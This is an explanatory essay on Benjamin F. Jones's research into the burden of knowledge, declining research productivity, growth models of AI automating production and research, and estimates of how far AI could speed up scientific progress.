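# Benjamin F. Jones on AI, research productivity and economic growth

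## Benjamin Jones and the evidence that research is getting harder

Benjamin F. Jones is an economist who holds a chair in entrepreneurship at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. He studies where new ideas come from and how they affect economic growth. According to AI Frontiers' *Benjamin Jones*, he worked at the US Treasury before serving as senior economist for macroeconomics at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2010–11, and is a non-resident senior fellow of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy. He is not Charles I. Jones, the Stanford growth theorist, but the two wrote a 2019 chapter on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion, which is listed in Kellogg School of Management's *Benjamin F. Jones*.

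In *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) told an audience of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that US income per head is now 18 to 20 times its 1870 level and that Americans live about 35 years longer. Most of that gain came from new ways of doing things. Travelling from Illinois to California took five or six months by covered wagon and takes under five hours by jet, an improvement that adding more wagons could not have achieved. If discovery drives growth, a technology that speeds up discovery could matter more than one that only makes existing goods cheaper, so economists now ask how AI will affect research. The effect depends partly on what already slows research down.

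Economists usually track technical progress through total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It goes up when a country gets more out of the same workers and machines. Research productivity is the progress that each researcher, or each dollar of research, yields. The idea production function is a formula that turns research inputs into new ideas or progress, and a common version reads:

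ΔA = c × R × A^φ

Here A is the level of productivity, ΔA is the amount added to it in a year, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) captures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers raises productivity by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage increase shrinks. If φ is below 0, the absolute amount shrinks too. For any φ under 1, the number of researchers must keep growing to sustain a steady percentage growth in productivity, at (1 − φ) times productivity's growth rate.

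Putting rough figures for the United States into the formula above gives a φ of about −0.6. Jones (2008) compiled occupational data in *Age and Great Invention* showing that the number of knowledge-producing workers grew about 19-fold over the 20th century, while productivity grew about sixfold. The average research worker in 2000 therefore added only 6/19, or 32 per cent, as much to productivity as one in 1900.

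### The burden of knowledge

Jones attributes this decline to the burden of knowledge, the idea that as knowledge grows, each researcher has to train longer and specialise more narrowly. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), he bases this explanation on the observations that people are not born at the frontier of knowledge and that the frontier moves. One generation can pass on its machines to the next with little effort, but each new engineer has to learn what earlier engineers knew, and can do so only as fast as a human being can learn.

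As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialize in a smaller field, which means they can carry out fewer ideas alone and need colleagues for the rest. Each individual then contributes less, and growth slows unless the number of researchers rises or the new knowledge makes them productive enough to compensate. Jones illustrates this with the invention of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped with the theory, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. The project lagged without Federico Faggin, probably the only person in the world who knew how.

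In the formal model, knowledge lies on a circle. One stretch might be electronics, another biochemistry. An innovator picks a spot and a breadth b, and has to learn everything along that stretch to the depth D of the current frontier. This education costs (b × D)^ε, so the same breadth costs more when the frontier is deeper. Ideas then arrive at random, and each requires expertise across some width of the circle. If that width exceeds the innovator's breadth, she needs partners. People choose between this career and a production job by comparing lifetime incomes, net of the cost of education.

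Solving the model for steady growth and collecting its terms into a single φ gives:

g = n × (1 − σ) / (1 − φ), where φ = χ − β × (δ − 1/ε)

The growth rate is g, population growth is n, and σ is the duplication from many people crowding into one speciality. χ is the direct effect of existing technology on a researcher's output. It is positive if better tools and theories help, and negative if the good ideas are running out. The other terms describe the burden. δ is the percentage by which knowledge deepens for each 1 per cent rise in productivity, and β is how strongly an innovator's output depends on breadth. When δ exceeds 1/ε, each new cohort chooses a narrower field than the last, and φ falls. With no duplication, χ at 0 and population growing at 1 per cent a year, productivity also grows at 1 per cent if there is no burden. A burden term of 1 lowers φ to −1 and halves growth to 0.5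 per cent.

Jones derived six predictions about individual innovators and compared them with data on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and the ages of about 55,000 inventors.

| Prediction | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Education rises over time | Age at first patent | Up about 0.6 years per decade |
| Specialisation rises over time, if the burden grows fast enough | How rarely solo inventors change field between patents | Up about 6% per decade |
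| Teamwork rises over time, on the same condition | Inventors per patent | Up about 17% per decade in the US |
| Specialisation is greater where knowledge is deeper | Field changes against the size of a patent's citation tree | Fewer changes with larger trees |
| Teams are larger where knowledge is deeper | Team size against the size of the tree | Larger teams with larger trees |
| Education does not differ between fields | Age at first patent in 36 technology categories | About 29 in 30 of the 36 |

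A patent's citation tree consists of the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. The size of the tree is a proxy for the amount of knowledge the invention builds on.

The least obvious prediction is that people study for the same length of time in every field, even though a drug chemist might seem to need more schooling than a furniture designer. In the model, people move towards fields that pay well until crowding evens out lifetime incomes. Everyone then spends the same share of the same income on education, and people in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead of studying longer. The patent records fit this surprisingly well. Drug patents had 2.9 inventors on average and amusement device patents had 1.4, yet inventors in both areas started at much the same age.

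The time trends are also broad. Team size rose in all 36 categories, age at first patent rose in 29, and solo inventors changed field less often in 34. The age figures rest on the weakest data. Patents don't list birth dates, so Jones matched names and postcodes against a public-records website. He obtained ages for only about 7.5 per cent of US inventors, all of whom had at some point held a patent they had not yet signed over to an employer. The specialisation measure covers only solo inventors, because a team can change field without any member learning anything new, and only those who filed again within three years.

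Longer training alone would be poor evidence of a burden of knowledge. Even in Jones's model, people study longer as the economy grows because larger markets make expertise pay better. But if inventors train for longer and still end up with a narrower field, the amount they need to learn to reach the frontier must have grown.

It is harder to tell how much this slows growth. Rising specialisation indicates that δ exceeds 1/ε, but the drag on growth also depends on β, which cannot be inferred from specialisation. Jones notes that patents per US research worker fell by about half after 1975 and considers this roughly consistent with the growth of teams. But teams that grow by 17 per cent a decade would cut patents per inventor by only about 30 per cent over that period, which leaves much of the fall unexplained. The order of presentation also changed before the paper was published in the *Review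 of Economic Studies* in 2009. The published abstract, which Klein (2009) reprinted in *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge*, puts the six findings first and then offers a model in which they emerge together. This order fits the more cautious reading of the result, which is that one mechanism accounts for six patterns, any of which could have another explanation.

### Great inventions, teams and changes of field

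Most patents are small advances. To study major ones, Jones collected the ages at which 544 Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work and 286 inventors listed in almanacs of technology made their inventions. The mean age rose by five to six years over the 20th century, or about eight after he controlled for field and country of birth. Some of the rise occurred because an older population contains more 50-year-olds who might invent something. Using census data and a subset of 294 US-born innovators, he attributed about 40 per cent of the eight-year trend to the ageing population and 60 per cent to a change in the ages at which people are productive.

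That change occurred entirely at the start of the career. Great innovators became active at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000, and the age at which they were most productive rose from around 30 to nearly 40. They did not compensate by becoming more productive late in life. By the end of the century, laureates also finished their highest degree about four years later, which accounts for half of the delay.

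Jones used the world wars to test whether training delays people's achievements or people simply mature at a certain age. Those who were between their first and final degrees when war broke out in 1914 or 1939 had been no different from earlier students, but they finished about two years late because they had to make up the lost training. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great achievements two to three years late. Jones found little such effect for the First World War, but the data included only ten people whose training it interrupted.

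Jones estimates that innovators' later start reduced their lifetime potential by 30 per cent over the century, and he attributes nearly half of the fall in output per research worker to this. The share is probably nearer a third, because the effects of the different causes multiply rather than add. The later start alone would leave output per worker at 70 per cent of its 1900 level, and other causes must explain the further fall to 32 per cent.

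Teams have grown in academic research as well as in patenting. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi published a study of team sizes on 19.9 million research papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. Over 45 years, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5, and teams grew in 170 of 171 subfields. Expensive equipment cannot fully explain this growth, because mathematicians need little of it and the share of mathematics papers written by teams still rose from 19 to 57 per cent. In the social sciences the share rose from 17.5 to 51.5 per cent.

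Team papers also attract more citations, and their lead has widened. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s the most-cited papers tended to come from people working alone, but by the end of the period a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo one to reach 1,000 citations. We would expect all this if one person can no longer know enough of a field. But cheaper communication and looser standards for authorship would also lead to more team papers.

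Citations are an imperfect guide to importance, too. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, as summarised on AcaWiki, used a different score, which is high when later work cites a paper but not that paper's own sources. As teams grew from 1 to 50 members, their papers fell by 70 percentiles on this score and their patents by 30. Larger teams may be better at extending a line of work and worse at starting one. If so, the growth of teams has a drawback that citation counts don't measure.

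A more direct sign of narrowing is the penalty researchers face when they change direction. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill, Jones and four colleagues scored each new paper or patent by its distance from its authors' earlier work, from 0 for more of the same to 1 for entirely new territory. The further people moved, the less likely they were to produce high-impact work. Jones's curves for papers from three decades show a penalty in the 1970s, a steeper one in the 1990s and a steeper one again in the 2010s. The patent data in the original paper stop in 1999, just as the internet was spreading and making other people's knowledge easier to access. If that lightened the load on researchers, the effect was not large enough to stop the penalty from growing.

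Jones connects the result to Einstein's 1932 remark that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". The falling curve does not prove that such a limit exists. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), suggested the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer as alternative explanations. Newcomers to a field may also lack reputation and contacts as well as knowledge, and any of these gaps would reduce their citations. None of these records measures how much a person has to know before doing original work, so the burden remains an inference from how people behave.

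### Fishing out and the fall in research productivity

The main rival explanation is fishing out, in which the easiest ideas are found first and the rest are harder for anyone to find. In the growth formula, this is a negative χ. A researcher who could absorb everything already known (a later section considers whether AI can) would escape the burden of knowledge, but the remaining ideas would still be harder to find.

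The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They calculate research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers. Their leading case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity across other products, industries and firms. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years, in a passage Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*.

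A halving every 13 years is a decline of about 5.3 per cent a year. If productivity grows at 2 per cent a year, the idea production function then implies a φ of about −1.7, well below the −0.6 that follows from Benjamin Jones's figures for the whole century. The gap suggests how much φ depends on the period and on what one counts as research. Both values are negative, though, so each researcher adds less than before even in absolute terms.

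*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that growth can stay steady while the yield per researcher falls, so long as research effort expands to match, as it did for a century. The worry is that growth could slow when countries run out of people to train as scientists and research effort can no longer keep up.

The measurements by Bloom and colleagues cannot separate the causes of the decline in research productivity. They compare research inputs with final results, so anything that hinders turning one into the other lowers the ratio. Fishing out and the burden of knowledge could both do this. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* emphasises another possible cause, the barriers that good ideas meet on the way to use. Jones acknowledges the difficulty of separating causes. His model allows for both fishing out and the burden of knowledge, and he leaves a precise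 test for fishing out to future work. But fishing out alone does not explain why inventors start later, stick to one field or work in bigger groups. These trends are therefore evidence that a burden exists, though they do not show how much of the total decline fishing out explains.

### When new theories replace old ones

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, doubts that the burden explains much of it. He objects mainly that knowledge often does not accumulate, because a new theory can make old learning unnecessary and so reduce the burden. By the 15th century, astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy had centuries of measurements and an elaborate system of circles upon circles, which could take a lifetime to master. Copernicus then put the sun in the middle, and the next improvement, from circular to elliptical orbits, required none of the old system.

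One reply is that this relief comes only to later generations, because a researcher who wants to overturn a theory still has to master it, if only to show where it fails and why the replacement does better. Complete replacement also seems unusual. Physics students still begin with Newton, a century after Einstein, because Newton's mechanics remain an excellent approximation for most purposes.

Tabarrok's point about tools is harder to answer. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without knowing how to make a chip, and scientists use electron microscopes they could never build. Such specialisation reduces what people need to learn and speeds up research. The objection does not contradict Jones's model, which allows existing technology to help researchers through χ. But it means that narrower expertise is not always a loss, and the key question becomes the size of β, which the patent records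 do not settle.

He also suggests that the ageing of scientists and the growth of teams reflect decaying institutions, in which funders avoid risk and established networks of reviewers reward their own members. This might well describe parts of academic science. It explains the patent evidence less well, because companies own about 80 per cent of US patents and do not depend on grant panels. Jones found that teams were growing and inventors were getting their first patents later in every category of patent owner, including companies and governments.

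In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge can fall if a scientific revolution simplifies a field, as seems to have happened in physics. Jones found that physicists' ages at their doctorate and at their prize-winning work both dropped in the early 20th century, reached a minimum in the late 1920s as quantum mechanics took its final form, and have climbed since. The other Nobel fields had no comparable revolution or dip. The effect Tabarrok describes is therefore real, but it appears only once in a century of data across four fields. It may also have a second cause. Kellogg School of Management (2011) reported that the share of great physics contributions that were theoretical peaked in 1933, so young physicists may have done well partly because many discoveries were then being made in theory, which suits the young.

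## Growth theory: what happens when AI automates production and research

If each researcher achieves less than before, one way to keep growth going is to let machines do more of the work. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what might follow in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter they circulated in 2017 and published in 2019. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago with machines such as the spinning jenny and the steam engine. Any such theory has to fit the fact that, despite automation, US growth and the split of income between workers and owners of capital stayed fairly stable for most of the 20th century.

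### Tasks and bottlenecks

In their task model, production consists of many tasks, each of which people or machines perform. Output is a kind of average across the tasks:

Y = A × (average of X^θ)^(1/θ)

Y is output, X is the amount of each task done, and A is the general level of technology. The bottleneck parameter θ (theta) sets how much scarce tasks limit output. When θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, so plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At −1 it is a harmonic average, and at lower values output depends even more on the scarcest tasks.

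Suppose there are two equally important tasks, with one unit of each, and a machine then makes the first one unlimited. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic average rises only from 1 to 2, because the reciprocals are now 0 and 1, their average is one half, and the reciprocal of one half is 2. Infinite progress on half the tasks therefore only doubles output. If θ is −4, output rises by 19 per cent.

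The chapter combines this with the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that fast-improving industries, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Food gets cheaper, people don't eat enough extra to make up for the lower price, and their spending moves to things that are still expensive. Essential activities that improve slowly therefore tend to take a growing share of spending and limit growth, which is known as Baumol's cost disease.

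The authors use computing as a cautionary example. The Colossus machine of 1943 performed about 500,000 operations a second and the fastest computer of 2016 about 9 × 10^16, more than 10^11 times as many, yet economic growth did not accelerate. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones adds that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

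Bottlenecks would explain this, but they aren't the only possible explanation. Charles Jones allows in the slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that growth might have slowed without computers. Computing would then have contributed a lot to growth even though the growth rate stayed stable.

### Automating the production of goods

The chapter starts from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which θ is 0. If machines perform a share α of the tasks, capital earns a share α of income, and income per head grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology. Raising α from a third to a half would lift growth from 1.5 to 2 times g. Under this model, automation should have raised both growth and capital's share, but neither rose for most of the 20th century.

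Aghion and colleagues get a different result by setting θ below 0. If a is the automation share, K the stock of machines and L the number of workers, output becomes:

Y = A × [a × (K/a)^θ + (1 − a) × (L/(1 − a))^θ]^(1/θ)

Automating another task spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. Since workers are the scarce input, the second effect matters more, and automation acts much like an increase in the workforce. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the number of workers per remaining task grows at a steady rate, and the economy grows steadily too.

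Automation then pushes capital's share of income up as machines take over more tasks, and down as machine-made goods get cheaper and people spend relatively less on them. In the paper's simulation, growth settles at 2 per cent a year and capital's share at about one-third, so workers still receive about two-thirds of income even as the share of tasks that are automated approaches 100 per cent.

Capital's eventual share is (s/(g + δ))^θ, where s is the fraction of output that people invest, g is now the growth rate of output and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. If investment is 21 per cent, growth 2 per cent and depreciation 5 per cent, s/(g + δ) is 3, so with θ at −1 capital receives one-third. At that θ, growth is twice the rate of automation, so 2 per cent growth requires machines to take over only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

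Footnote 8 of the chapter gives an important exception, which the authors credit to Pascual Restrepo: the steady outcome fails if automation is too fast relative to investment. In the example above, the limit is 8 per cent of remaining tasks a year, the rate at which growth plus depreciation equals the investment rate. Above that limit, machines become the scarce input, capital's share approaches 100 per cent, and growth settles at 16 per cent a year, which is the investment rate minus depreciation. An economy approaching near-complete automation might therefore grow at 2 per cent or 16 per cent a year, depending on how quickly it automates.

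The model holds the investment rate fixed, though the rate matters a great deal here. Seth Benzell, one of two economists who reviewed the chapter in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considered this its main weakness. In his own models, young people save out of their wages and older people spend, so automation that moves income from the young to the old can reduce saving enough to leave later generations poorer.

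The steady result also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. But machines keep improving after they take over a task, as when the tractor replaced the plough. With such improvements, the model generally produces accelerating growth or a changing capital share. The authors roughly matched the US record by switching automation on and off every 30 years in the model. The other reviewer, Philip Trammell, admired the basic model but found this addition awkward. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu offered a neater solution in 2024. In their model, automation raises capital's share while better machines lower it, so growth can be steady while automation is far from complete.

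There was little direct evidence when the chapter appeared. The motor industry installed more than 56 per cent of new industrial robots in 2014. Across US industries, the authors found little relation between robot use and changes in capital's share over the previous decade. They caution that market power and unions also affect capital's share, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the theory.

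### Automating research

The same reasoning applies to the idea production function. Researchers, like other workers, have tasks that machines can take over, from sequencing genomes to solving equations. With θ below 0 and φ below 1, a single burst of automation makes the economy richer but does not change its long-run growth rate, because human researchers remain the scarce input. Continuing automation does change it:

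growth = (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ)

Here g_S is the growth in the number of researchers and g_C is the gain from automating research, which comes from concentrating researchers on ever fewer tasks. If φ is −1 and the number of researchers grows at 1 per cent a year, growth without automation is again 0.5 per cent. If automation adds 2 per cent a year to effective research effort, growth is 3/2, or 1.5 per cent.

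Even with a constant number of researchers, growth would be 1 per cent. Automation could therefore play the role that population growth plays in the standard theory. The result depends on automation continuing at the assumed pace, and slides on the chapter raise the possibility that automation can continue only if the population grows.

### Four routes to a growth explosion

The authors also ask when growth might keep accelerating instead of settling at a faster, steady rate, and they distinguish two cases. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at any given moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Infinite output is a mathematical limit, and a real economy would presumably hit a constraint that the equations omit before reaching it.

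Complete automation of goods production leads to Type I. Workers are no longer a bottleneck, so output is A × K and growth is g + sA − δ, where g is again the growth rate of technology. With the same investment and depreciation as before and technology improving by 2 per cent a year, the economy grows at 18 per cent when A is 1 and 39 per cent when A is 2.

Complete automation of research can lead to a Type II explosion. New ideas make the economy richer, a richer economy builds more machines, and the machines find more ideas. This process is roughly ΔA = A^(1 + φ), which explodes if φ is above 0. In this simplified model, the explosion comes after 1/(φ × the initial growth rate) years, or 100 years if φ is 0.5 and growth starts at 2 per cent. But the figures for φ in the previous section were −0.6 and −1.7, and with values like these, automating research alone would not cause an explosion.

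Trammell pointed out in his review that automating both goods production and research completely always produces a Type II explosion in this framework, and he thought this could have been the chapter's headline result. Ideas may get harder to find, but the machines that do the research can also build more machines, and their numbers grow fast enough to compensate.

An explosion is possible with partial automation too if θ is 0, so that bottlenecks are weaker. The condition is:

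[σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)] > 1

Two of these letters had other meanings in the previous section. Here α is the automation share in goods production, β is the automation share in research, and σ is the percentage by which a 1 per cent increase in ideas directly raises output. The first bracket is the percentage increase in machines that eventually follows from 1 per cent more ideas, and the second is the percentage increase in ideas that eventually follows from 1 per cent more machines. If their product exceeds 1, each round of the loop is bigger than the last. When α, β and φ are all one half, this happens for any σ above one half. With φ at −1 and σ at 1, if machines perform the same share of tasks in goods production and research, that share has to exceed two-thirds.

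The published proof of this result contained an algebra error in its last step, which was meant to show that growth speeds up at least as fast as a certain power of A. Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, so the condition stands. Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter credits him and links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that Jones calls elegant. The condition applies only at θ = 0, so it supports the case for an explosion less than it may seem to. When θ is below 0, a fixed set of tasks that only people can do is enough to prevent an explosion.

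Finally, an AI's intelligence might explode as it improves itself, even if no one has automated the rest of the economy. The effect on the economy may be modest if physical tasks are essential and the AI cannot improve them much. If it can keep finding better ways to do them, output explodes as well.

### What could prevent an explosion

The most obvious obstacle is that some essential tasks may never be automated. In that case, growth could still be higher than it is today, but it could not accelerate without limit.

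Ideas may also get harder to find, since AI might lift the burden of knowledge but could not prevent fishing out, the depletion of ideas left to discover. The authors write that AI may solve a problem with the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. This is a good objection to an explosion from automated research or self-improving AI, but it is weaker against complete automation of the economy, where the number of researchers can grow without limit.

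Natural laws might hold growth back even then. Power stations have improved only modestly since the Second World War, and Carnot's theorem limits how efficiently any engine can turn heat into work. If a superintelligence became infinitely productive at 90 per cent of tasks but made no progress on the rest, output would rise tenfold with θ at −1, or by 78 per cent with θ at −4, and then stop growing.

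The last objection is that AI could weaken firms' incentive to pay for human research. The chapter's appendix models innovations that need a first step by machines and a second by human researchers. Each innovation displaces the one before it. As AI speeds up the first step, the next innovation arrives sooner and an inventor has less time to profit from the current one. In the extreme case, the return on human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. This result holds only if human researchers remain necessary and their work is funded for private profit, so public funding might avoid it.

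### From theory to forecasts

People who forecast the effects of AI have drawn very different conclusions from models of this kind. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treated explosive growth as a serious possibility, as did a survey by Trammell and Anton Korinek, first circulated in 2020 and revised in 2023. Both used these models and stressed the feedback loop between automated research and production.

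Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti instead emphasise the bottlenecks, which they call weak links, in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research in November. Their model adds machines that improve at different rates and lets new ideas speed up automation. In the March draft, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI follows past patterns of automation. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060.

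These forecasts rest on an estimate of past automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by querying ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. The March draft implies that 87 per cent of productivity growth in US private business since 1950 would have disappeared if no more tasks had been automated after that year. The January draft implied that essentially all of it would have disappeared. The January draft also forecast that output would be only 4 per cent above its normal path by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060. The general result, a slow acceleration, changed less between drafts than the exact figures did.

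When bottlenecks are strong, failures reduce output much more than successes raise it. In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, Neely (2026) reports that a tenfold productivity gain on tasks worth 1 per cent of GDP raises output by less than 1 per cent, while a tenfold loss on the same tasks cuts it by 68 per cent. These figures come from the formula with θ set to −4.

Critics mostly question how long people will remain the bottleneck. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 per cent by 2040, but forecasts at least 30 per cent by then because robots should match human workers at most economically necessary tasks by about 2030. Labour would then no longer be scarce, though energy might be. In a 2026 model by Davidson and his co-authors, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises,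 an explosion can occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In this model, as in footnote 8, the speed of automation matters as much as the strength of the bottlenecks.

Charles Jones's later work covers a much wider range. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the years to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows at 15 per cent a year. They present these as scenarios rather than predictions. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to a disclosure in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay. Anthropic approached him about joining after he finished the essay.

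Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI to become enormously more capable but doubt that economic growth will explode soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), they call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7 per cent a year would double the economy in 15 years. They accept that textbook models can produce explosive growth, but think this depends on too many things happening together. Automation would have to spread quickly across the whole economy and speed up research. People would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, firms would have to invest enough, and cyberattacks would have to do little damage. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per head will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

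A separate objection is that growth statistics may be the wrong measure. Coey (2025) imagines an economy that produces houses and computer code, in which only coding improves. Code becomes so cheap that almost no spending goes to it, so further improvements in coding barely affect measured growth. Measured growth falls to zero, yet people have far more code and may be much better off.

How much better off people become depends on how severe the bottleneck is. In Coey's simplest case, people want houses and code in fixed proportions, and their well-being only doubles. But if θ is −0.1, unlimited progress on half the tasks eventually makes output about 1,000 times larger, even though growth still falls to zero in the end. Statisticians would normally record such a gain as a long period of growth. They could miss much of it if people's tastes change as they get richer, or if the figures fail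 to capture new and better products, as happened with artificial lighting. Very large gains in living standards are therefore compatible with low growth at the end of the process, but harder to reconcile with low growth throughout.

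## A model of how much AI can speed up a research field

Growth models usually treat research as a single activity, but AI may help a mathematician far more than a cancer researcher, so Benjamin Jones has also asked what AI could do for individual fields. He began his April 2026 talk in San Francisco with the case for optimism, which rests on how people find new ideas. He compares research to walking down an endless corridor of closed doors, most of which open onto broom closets and a few onto palaces. Inventors mostly combine existing things, and even a short list of ingredients allows more combinations than anyone could try. People rely on expertise to pick the promising ones, so they search close to what they already know.

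As the burden of knowledge grows, each person is expert in a smaller share of what is known. A large language model trains on text from almost every field and costs very little per question, so it could suggest combinations of ideas that no specialist would think of. Jones's best examples so far are narrower systems from Google DeepMind. GNoME learned from the known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. AlphaFold, which won its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins.

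If AI can supply missing expertise, research teams should get smaller. The Wright brothers designed an aeroplane by themselves, while designing and making a modern jet engine takes people from about 30 PhD disciplines. Jones expects AI to stand in for some of these specialists. He had heard that team sizes were already falling, but called this hearsay. Even if confirmed, a fall wouldn't necessarily show that AI was supplying missing expertise, because teams could also shrink by giving AI the work of research assistants, as Jones has done with some tasks.

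Even if AI lifted the burden of knowledge, it could still run short of ideas, as Aghion and colleagues argued with their analogy of the fishermen and the pond. Finding an idea is also often only the start of the work. Someone has to make and test the materials that GNoME proposes. A drug designer who knows a protein's shape still has to find a compound that acts on it, then test that compound in cells, animals and people.

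### Better machines and more automation

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that covers all these steps. In the model, a laboratory, company or whole field has a fixed budget and wants as much progress as possible on some outcome, such as survival from a particular cancer. The work consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. The laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more of it per dollar than a person would.

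The effect of AI then depends on the automation share, on how productive the machines are at their tasks, and on the bottleneck parameter θ, which now describes research tasks. If machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by a multiple η:

η = (1 − (1 − λ^−b) × s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here s is the machine share of research spending, which Jones sets at one-third because labour accounts for about two-thirds in the United States. With θ at −1, b is one half. If machines become 10 times as productive, λ^−b is 0.316, the outer bracket is 0.772, and progress is 1.68 times as fast. Progress is 2.04 times as fast if machines become 100 times as productive, and only 2.25 times as fast if they become infinitely productive.

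That ceiling is the product of two equal effects. Perfect machines remove the third of the bottleneck caused by machine tasks, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. They also cost almost nothing to use, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people instead of two-thirds of it, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5.

Even 2.25 overstates how much AI could speed up progress, because the third of the budget it is based on also pays for buildings, materials and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, progress is 1.44 times as fast even when AI is infinitely productive at them.

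AI can speed up progress much more if it also takes over tasks from people. When machine productivity is unlimited, the multiple is (ρ × (1 − s))^(−1/b), where ρ is the fraction of their present tasks that people keep. If machines take over a quarter of these tasks, ρ is 0.75 and progress can be at most 4 times as fast. If they take over 90 per cent, the limit is 225 times. The table shows results from Jones's formula for both kinds of advance together, with machines doing half of all tasks at the start.

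| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than now | 10 times as productive | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | Unlimited |

Automating more research tasks has a limited effect by itself. The model's starting figures imply that machines are four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they already do. If machines took over all the remaining tasks with the same advantage, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Large gains require machines that can do many research tasks and do them very well.

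Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, because the Industrial Revolution raised growth by a factor of 10 to 20. With θ at −1, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over about 53 per cent of the tasks that people now do. Beyond that point, the machine productivity required falls quickly as automation widens, from roughly 100 times the current level at 60 per cent to roughly 10 times at 80 per cent.

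The model can be used to assess a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If these AIs can do fewer than half of the tasks that humans do in a field, they cannot speed it up tenfold, however many there are. People who agree about how clever AI will be may therefore still disagree about whether to expect a tenfold gain, because they differ on how much research can be done on a computer.

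### From one field to the whole economy

Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy, so a tenfold acceleration in one field would not make the economy grow ten times as fast. Suppose half of all spending goes to industries whose productivity growth jumps from 2 to 20 per cent a year, while the rest stay at 2 per cent. Average growth is 11 per cent at first, but Baumol's cost disease then pulls it back towards 2 per cent. Similarly, a cure for heart disease adds a limited number of years of life if cancer and dementia remain.

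Much smaller gains would still matter. Jones puts productivity growth since the Industrial Revolution at 1.8 per cent a year. If AI made progress 1.44 times as fast, as in the case where it does half of the machine tasks, growth would be 2.6 per cent. Over 150 years that would multiply living standards by about 50, compared with about 15 at the old rate.

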